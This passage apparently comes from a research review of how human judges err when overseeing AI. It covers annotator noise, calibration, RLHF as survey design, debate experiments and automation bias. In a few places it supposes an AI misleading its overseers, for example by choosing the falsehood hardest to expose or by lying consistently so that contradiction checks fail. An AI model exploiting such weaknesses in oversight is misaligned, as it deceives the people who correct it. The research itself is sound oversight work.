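β*ⱼ* is the difficulty of item *j*, which might be an ambiguous claim that everyone misreads. ρ*ᵢ* is a lasting tendency of judge *i*, who may know no medicine and so reject true medical claims week after week. σ*ᵢⱼₜ* is a slip on occasion *t*, perhaps from tiredness. Asking the same judge again averages out the slips. Adding judges also averages out personal tendencies, as long as the judges err in different directions. Neither method corrects the error on an item that misleads everyone.

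Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had decided whether one sentence followed from the other. Errors varied more between items than between annotators or occasions, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. However, the researchers identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotators' own behaviour. They also counted any departure from the consensus as an error, so a mistake that all four annotators made would have counted as correct.

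Inconsistent judges may bias results as well as add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people who had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system. The more inconsistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether excluding these raters would improve a reward model. Screening recruits for demographic, political or psychological traits would not identify inconsistent raters, because those traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

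### Telling true claims from false ones

Even when the ground truth is available, a single accuracy figure mixes a judge's ability to tell true from false with a general readiness to say yes. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. They take the hit rate *H*, the proportion of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate *F*, the proportion of false claims that the judge accepts. They then calculate

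sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A judge who cannot tell true claims from false ones has a *d*′ of 0. A judge with a negative *c* leans towards accepting claims, and one with a positive *c* leans towards rejecting them.

A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.1 and a *c* of about −0.3, since *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25. If half the claims are true, this judge is right 70% of the time. A second judge who accepts 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones is also right 70% of the time, but has a *d*′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about −0.9. The second judge is better at telling true claims from false ones but far too ready to accept claims in general.

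The two judges need different help. If instructions to be stricter removed the second judge's lean without affecting sensitivity, that judge's accuracy would rise to about 78%. The same instructions would raise the first judge's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so that judge would need more expertise or better evidence to improve. These predictions assume that a judge's impressions of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width. Experimenters can check this by having judges rate their confidence.

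Raw accuracy also changes with the mix of claims. With no change in ability, the first judge would be right 78% of the time if nine claims in ten were true, and 62% of the time if one in ten were. An auditor who approves everything would be 99% accurate if one item in a hundred were sabotaged.

### Measuring confidence

A judge who states a probability gives more information than one who only picks a side. The Brier score measures the accuracy of those probabilities. For each question, the experimenter takes the probability that the judge gave to an answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A judge who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while a judge who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

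Because the errors are squared, judges get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated judge rates at 80% turn out to be right. Suppose a judge reports 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. Reporting 70% would have improved the score to 0.21 without changing any verdicts. But good calibration is not enough. On questions with two possible answers, someone who tosses a coin and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated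 but useless as a judge.

Experimenters can also measure a judge's accuracy on confident verdicts alone. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts and is at least 90% confident in 40 of them. If the judge gets 36 of those 40 right and 33 of the other 60, accuracy is 90% on the confident verdicts and 69% overall. A developer could train on the 40 confident verdicts and send the other questions to other judges. Experimenters also have to report the share of verdicts that were confident, because a judge who is confident only twice and right both times scores 100%. Selecting by confidence also favours easy questions and falsehoods persuasive enough to make a judge feel sure. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving confident verdicts more weight would improve training.

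### When disagreement is not error

All these measures of error assume there is a right answer. But people may disagree about how a chatbot should reply to someone in distress because they care about different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same rubric and instructions. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

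The psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent directions, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical outlooks, emphasizing safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the scores erases these outlooks. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, averaging their scores to 3 rates the reply as mediocre, though neither of them thinks it is.

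The interviews show that the psychiatrists had reasons, but some of those reasons could be mistaken. It is partly a factual question whether a firm or a warm reply does more to keep a suicidal person safe, and following up real patients might answer it. Three raters are also too few to show how common each outlook is in the profession.

Chew and colleagues allow for differing standards by holding each judge to their own, counting a verdict as an error if the judge later rejects it. In their sentence data, this reversed the pattern of errors, so that nearly all the variation was between judges and almost none between items. The apparent source of error therefore depended on whose standard was used. However, a judge's later approval is weak evidence that a verdict was right, because people can stand by a mistake.

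Whether developers should want judges to agree depends on why they consult them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes judges who apply the designers' standards, judges who supply evidence and judges who have authority because they represent the public. Agreement is a sensible check on judges who apply the designers' standards or report on facts. If judges represent a divided public, or supply evidence of what it thinks, their disagreement is part of the result. When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, it wanted annotators to follow its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft threshold for selecting annotators. Coyne considers the threshold consistent with that aim, but it would bias a sample meant to represent the public.

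### Feedback collection as survey design

Survey researchers have long dealt with people who misunderstand a question or have no opinion about it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation, because it collects and combines people's answers and then determines what a system may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in construct validity (whether a question measures the intended concept) and in how developers define the population, combine the answers and interpret them. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out or merge their disagreements. By Coyne's distinction, this is legitimate if the developer wants its own standards applied, but misleading if the developer presents the result as what people in general prefer. D'Alonzo and colleagues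 also read OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and judge current disclosure too limited for outsiders to assess whose preferences a system reflects.

Wording can change what a question measures. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference if each rater interprets the word consistently. Survey researchers look for such differences by interviewing people about how they understood the question, or by comparing patterns of answers between groups. They can also test the effect of a phrase by giving two versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of the sample.

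Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. On the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. With so few pairs, that figure depends heavily on whether the requests in each pair meant the same thing.

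Some people answer without having an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many had no settled view. Something similar happens when people rate AI output. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one rater scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot returned a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Surveys often let people answer "don't know", and developers can let raters choose a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose a tie in 148 of 821 comparisons. Without that option, their answers to these would have been recorded as preferences.

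Researchers usually guard against order effects by randomising which answer appears first. A judge may still favour one position, but the better answer is equally likely to appear in either, so the bias becomes noise that more data can reduce instead of a systematic error. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time.

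Sampling errors need a different remedy. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer cautious medical advice, but only 40% of the people willing to work as raters do. Hiring more raters from the same pool brings the estimate closer to 40%. Survey researchers would first define the population whose opinion they want, then draw a random sample from it or reweight the answers to match it. *AAPOR short course 2026*, teaching material for survey researchers, applies similar reasoning to choosing which items people label. If a developer collects verdicts mostly on everyday requests, even a representative panel will provide little evidence about how people judge rare and dangerous ones.

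## Does hearing two AI systems argue make people judge more accurately?

In experiments with human judges, debate has raised accuracy by between 0 and 28 percentage points compared with hearing no arguments. It has usually worked better than consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. The earliest results were the least encouraging. Debate's benefit seems to depend heavily on what judges can see for themselves and what they already know.

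### Early experiments without a benefit

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 professional writers to stand in for AI debaters. Each question was about a story of around 5,000 words and had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. A writer argued for one answer in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

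The researchers recruited 194 judges online and gave them 90 seconds to search the story. Judges had either the story alone, the story and both sides' extracts, or the story, extracts and arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who knew the story. Judges got 68% of these right with the story alone, 73% with the extracts and 72% with the arguments added. On the other questions, too, accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments than with the extracts alone. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

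Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was to blame, because the writers had worked independently and nobody had pointed out the flaws in anyone else's case. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial run, gave them up to five minutes for each verdict and let them abstain. With the story and extracts, judges were right 75% of the time and wrong 17%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the payments to discourage judges from giving verdicts they were less than 75% sure of.

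The follow-up had only 16 judges, so it could have missed a small benefit. The judges in both experiments could also look at the story, so an argument was useful only if it contained something they couldn't find by searching.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues didn't let judges read the story, so they had only the debaters' arguments and certified quotations. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. The consultancies lasted longer than the debates (4 rounds on average, against 2.7) and revealed more of the story, so seeing more material doesn't explain why judges were more accurate in debates.

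The researchers then examined the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked or misused good evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's lies.

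Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). It also kept repeating itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared. Michael and colleagues concluded that the benefit of debate probably grows as the debaters become more skilful. Their comparison is loose, though, because they added consultancy and the AI debaters months after the first human debates, and the participants changed in between.

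Khan and colleagues tested the idea with AI debaters that selected their most persuasive drafts. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and the same 900-word limit. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript. Judges who read finished transcripts were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

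The researchers varied persuasiveness mainly with AI judges. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the honest side more, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate when two weaker models debated, though that test used different questions, which may have been harder.

These results come from 21 judges whom Khan and colleagues selected from 30 trainees, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The honest debater's choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the judges' errors in debates. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on a question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from averaging out mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters.

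### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject that people feel more strongly about than the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They screened 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges: 34 who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 factual COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had tested against scientific papers. For each claim, a judge gave a verdict, talked to two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and gave a second verdict. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

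Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points from where they started, while consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' from 59% to 64%. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, because a test of whether the protocol's effect depended on prior belief was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

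In consultancies, a single adviser can strongly sway a judge. Across both groups, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. Judges who began with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it kept that answer only 49% of the time. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

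After debates, the judges' probability estimates earned a Brier score of 0.231 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After consultancies, their score was 0.335, which is worse than that baseline.

### The 2026 experiment on mistaken beliefs

The largest study so far is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues analysed verdicts from 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. The researchers wrote a true and a false general statement for each of ten topics, followed by ten pairs of more specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the general question was whether anyone had built one that could fly reliably faster than sound. One specific question was whether the United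 States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and given up.

Participants first picked a general statement, which showed whether they began with the right idea. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates used no hidden text and no software that verified quotations. Each participant judged only one debate.

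Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In the consultancy group of 80 people, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet the consultancy group's average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points in the debate group.

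Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question that was debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. The benefit should also have carried over easily here, because the researchers had told the debaters to argue in line with the general statements, so anyone who read an honest case about the 1970s ban also learned that supersonic airliners existed.

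After a debate, more confident verdicts were more likely to be right. Among people who had judged the debated question, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met the threshold. People who had been less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

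#### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' votes by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 trios after they had judged it individually. The trios' majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. This was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments, but only two more of the 72 trios were right than under a simple majority.

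Other participants discussed the question after reading the debate. Some did this in small groups, chatting online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Others each talked to two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the conversation, and neither increase was statistically significant. Discussion made both sets of participants more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

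#### The AI judges

The researchers gave the same debates to eight AI models and found no consistent benefit. The facts were probably in the models' training data, and most of the larger models were already right about 85% of the time or more. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. The smallest models did worst, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed half the judges to start from a false belief, two models improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more of the two, from 50% to 60%.

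Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models, but did not help when they were copies of one model. Judges in the single-model panels tended to give in to the majority, and a minority gave in more often when it was right than when it was wrong. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges with personas modelled on the study's human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, higher than the human judges. Results for AI judges therefore vary with the model, the task and the instructions.

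### How strong is the 2026 result?

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it started below chance. With 92 people, the final score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%. Accuracy among those who began with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong at the end.

The people who later took part in discussions help check the size of the effect, because they had read the same kind of debate and given a verdict before talking to anyone. When they are added to the main group, 157 of the 324 people (48.5%) were right before reading a debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards, which is clearly above chance. The combined result is better evidence that debate helped, but it suggests a gain of about 10 points rather than 16.

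The gain also depends on how many people start out wrong. Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to hold the false general belief, and they discarded surplus responses at random where necessary to keep the balance. Among the 324 people, about 35% of those who began wrong switched to the right answer, and 16% of those who began right switched away. If the same rates held in a group where 80% began right, accuracy after the debate would be

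0.84 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.74

Debate would then have made the group less accurate. At these rates, the break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 69%. A better-informed group might well have different rates, since its members would probably hold on to correct answers more firmly. But the calculation shows why a developer could not expect a gain of 10 or 16 points from judges who already know the subject.

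The comparison with consultancy is also less conclusive than it looks. The debate group finished 9 points ahead, but with samples this small the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The change within each group is stronger evidence, since the debate group gained 16 points while the consultancy group lost 2.5. However, the debate group began 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. The formats also differed, because people questioned the consultant but only read the debate.

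Some of the answers are open to dispute. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no specialists checked them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A judge who takes "organ" to mean something a surgeon could transplant might reasonably disagree. Statements like this add noise to the scores, and could bias them if the debaters exploited the ambiguity.

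The researchers also assigned the debaters one true and one false statement to defend, matched for length and detail. An AI system trying to mislead its overseers could pick whichever falsehood was hardest to expose. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures average rather than worst-case performance, and their debaters had no training in winning debates.

### Why do the results differ?

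The table compares final accuracy across the experiments. In the last two, judges gave a verdict before hearing any arguments, and the accuracy of these initial verdicts differed between the debate and consultancy groups.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges saw of the source | No arguments | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | The story for 90 seconds, plus extracts | 73% | 72% | Not tested |
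| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | The story for up to five minutes, plus extracts | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Certified quotations | Not tested | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Certified quotations | Not tested | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Certified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | 63% and 61% | 70% | 60% |
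| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 41% and 51% | 58% | 49% |

Judges scored highest when they could not read the source but received certified quotations from it. The hidden text could explain why results changed after 2022, since the first three teams took their questions from the same collection, but the later experiments also had more practised debaters and judges with more training. No experiment in the table hid the text from some human judges and showed it to others while keeping everything else the same. The closest test is Kenton and colleagues' work with AI judges, in which debate helped mainly when the text was hidden.

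Much of the gain in judges' accuracy seems to come from the certified evidence itself. In the first 2022 experiment, the extracts helped the judges but the arguments did not. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge quotations alone, arguments alone or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had no quotations, which may be why their final accuracy was so much lower, but nobody has tested this by adding certified evidence to the same debates.

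Consultants also supplied quotations, so quotations cannot fully explain debate's advantage. An opponent also supplies the evidence that a consultant leaves out, and might not need to reply directly to do so. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge read two opposing cases, each written without seeing the other. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with one consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the benefit for this judge therefore came from reading both sides, and rebuttal added a little on harder questions.

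Differences in length do not seem to explain the results well. Adding rebuttals did not help in the 2022 study, and in the study of trained debaters the AI judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. The same team tested human judges with arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300, and their accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92% in every trial with the team's stronger models. Researchers have not yet tested whether human judges need several rounds when the debaters lie skilfully. Michael and colleagues found that some judges stopped too soon, which suggests that they might, but those judges chose when to stop and may have done so because the question already seemed easy.

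The judges' starting knowledge probably explains part of the difference between the two most recent studies. At the switching rates in Carro and colleagues' data, judges who began at 63%, as Rahman and colleagues' did, would have gained about 3 points. The actual gain was 7 points. Starting knowledge cannot explain the difference between 58% and 88%, because judges in the story experiments also began close to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The results fit that explanation, but none of these experiments tested it by giving some human judges a belief and comparing them with similar people without one. Carro and colleagues made this comparison with AI judges, but the models without an implanted belief already got most answers right, so the effect of the belief cannot be separated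 from that of knowing the facts.

The gap in ability between debaters and judges is the least settled explanation. Kenton and colleagues' results with AI judges were consistent with debate working best at a moderate gap, where the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and the smallest models too weak to assess the arguments. Yet the human judges benefited, even though the gap was presumably largest for them. Carro and colleagues call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap deliberately and people differ from AI models in more than ability.

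## When do judges defer to the AI, or hold on to their prior beliefs?

In most debate experiments, the researchers decide which answer each AI defends, so judges learn nothing from the side an AI takes. But people who oversee AI at work often know which answer the system prefers and that it is usually right, and both facts can influence them before they look at any evidence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief, whether or not the belief came from a machine. Suppose an accountant is checking an AI system's answer to a tax question. Automation bias might lead the accountant to approve the answer without opening the tax code. If the accountant does open it, confirmation bias might still lead them to stop reading at the rule the AI cited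 and miss an exception two paragraphs later.

The two biases combine once the accountant believes that the AI is usually right. The accountant adopts the AI's answer as their own belief, and confirmation bias then leads them to discount evidence against it. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 3 to 1. The accountant finds one passage that is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is right, and another that is twice as likely if it is wrong. These cancel out, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. An accountant who counts the first passage but explains away the second will put the odds at 6 to 1, and so will be 86% confident in the answer instead of 75%.

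People also defer more when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Disagreeing also takes more effort in most oversight, where approving an answer takes one click but rejecting it usually requires a reason.

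### Prior beliefs and the strength of an argument

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic demonstration of biased reading. The researchers showed 48 undergraduates, some for and some against capital punishment, two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one seeming to show that it does and the other that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported shifting their beliefs toward its conclusion.

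The experiment became famous for suggesting that mixed evidence drives opposing groups further apart, though later studies support this less well than its finding that people rate evidence with bias. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, found that people only occasionally moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one. This matters for oversight because a judge who underrates contrary evidence can still learn from it, unless it pushes them further toward their original view.

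Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and then judged them weaker. If the same happens in a debate between AI systems, the judge will examine an honest debater who contradicts the judge's beliefs more strictly than a dishonest one who agrees with them.

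Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared how much belief and argument quality affect people's ratings of political arguments. Their participants said how true they found political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated arguments for those claims. Some arguments offered good evidence, and others were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that belief affected the ratings about three times as much as quality did. Whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating the arguments made no apparent difference. In one experiment, left-wing and right-wing versions of an argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side gave the higher rating to the version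 that supported their own view.

*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment in which 112 Americans rated their beliefs on a seven-point scale and the quality of arguments on a six-point scale. They rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step up the belief scale added 0.20 points, or 1.2 points from one end to the other. A self-contradictory argument could therefore match a good one if the reader's belief was three or four steps more favourable to it. Quality would have looked more important if the bad arguments had been worse. Strong believers showed no sign of being less able to tell good arguments from bad, since their beliefs raised or lowered the ratings of both kinds.

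Using prior beliefs in this way can be rational. A physicist who sees a design for a perpetual motion machine can reasonably assume that it contains a mistake before finding one. It is an error to mark down an argument because of a belief and then treat the argument's apparent weakness as new support for that belief, because this counts the same evidence twice. Even reasonable use of prior beliefs causes a problem if the verdict will be used to train an AI system, because the verdict partly reflects what the judge thought before the protocol began.

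### Questioning an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when judges know that an AI is usually but not always right. In their first experiment, they recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When the researchers asked an OpenAI model the same questions directly, it answered three of each person's four correctly.

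Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They could not use the internet. They received advice from an earlier study, such as asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

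Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. The model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases with a final verdict, and participants were right in 72 of these. Their overall score implies that they also missed the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases the model got right, so they lost more by doubting correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

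Only some of the 72 successes show that people can catch an AI's mistakes. In 20, the model had earlier chosen the wrong answer but argued for the right one during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model, combined what it told them on different occasions, or both. In four of the rest, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Looking for contradictions works on a model that answers inconsistently, but would probably fail against one that was consistently wrong or lied competently.

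Reading both arguments made participants less inclined to follow the model. Their confidence in its answer rose by the equivalent of going from 50% to 83% without the arguments, and from 50% to 74% with them. Participants who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although this analysis was unplanned. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved.

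Probability estimates were also worse with the arguments. The average Brier score was 0.376 with them and 0.329 without (lower is better). These figures probably add up the squared errors for both answers, in which case someone who always said 50% would score 0.5 rather than the usual 0.25. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's high accuracy. When a model is right three times out of four, people who trust it confidently get good scores on most questions, and doubt worsens their scores more often than it improves them. The same doubt would improve the scores if the model were usually wrong.

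Half the participants were told they would receive a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on similar questions, but this made no significant difference. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person came close with unusually long conversations that raised the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues suspect the length simply gave the model more chances to correct itself.

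### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Seven minutes of conversation per question may be too little time to fairly test what a careful judge can do. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for at least $17.50 a question. The questions covered surgery, Lojban translation and the two kinds of law.

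For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and revised their probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

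The lists did not help. Participants with them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, and neither group beat GPT-4. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The lists themselves may have been part of the problem, since specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

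Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. An explanation can contain five true statements and one false step, and someone who confirms the five may feel they have checked all of it. Participants' research helped somewhat, because they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but it did not reliably lead them to the mistake.

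Confirmation bias is a plausible reason, but the experiment does not isolate it. The internet may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people would have grown more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which people see GPT-4's answer before they start their research, then comparing the two groups on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

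Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who researched the questions without GPT-4, though they did not assign them at random. This group averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but its scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answers without the lists. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The people who saw GPT-4's answers may have had similar scores because most of them followed those answers. If so, seeing the answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best, but ten people are too few to tell.

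Hiding the AI's answer may not prevent this, because a judge may be able to guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this effect implicit consultancy. If the question is whether a model is honest about its own aims, everyone knows the model would say yes. An evaluator who has seen the model do excellent work for months may already believe it when the debate begins.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

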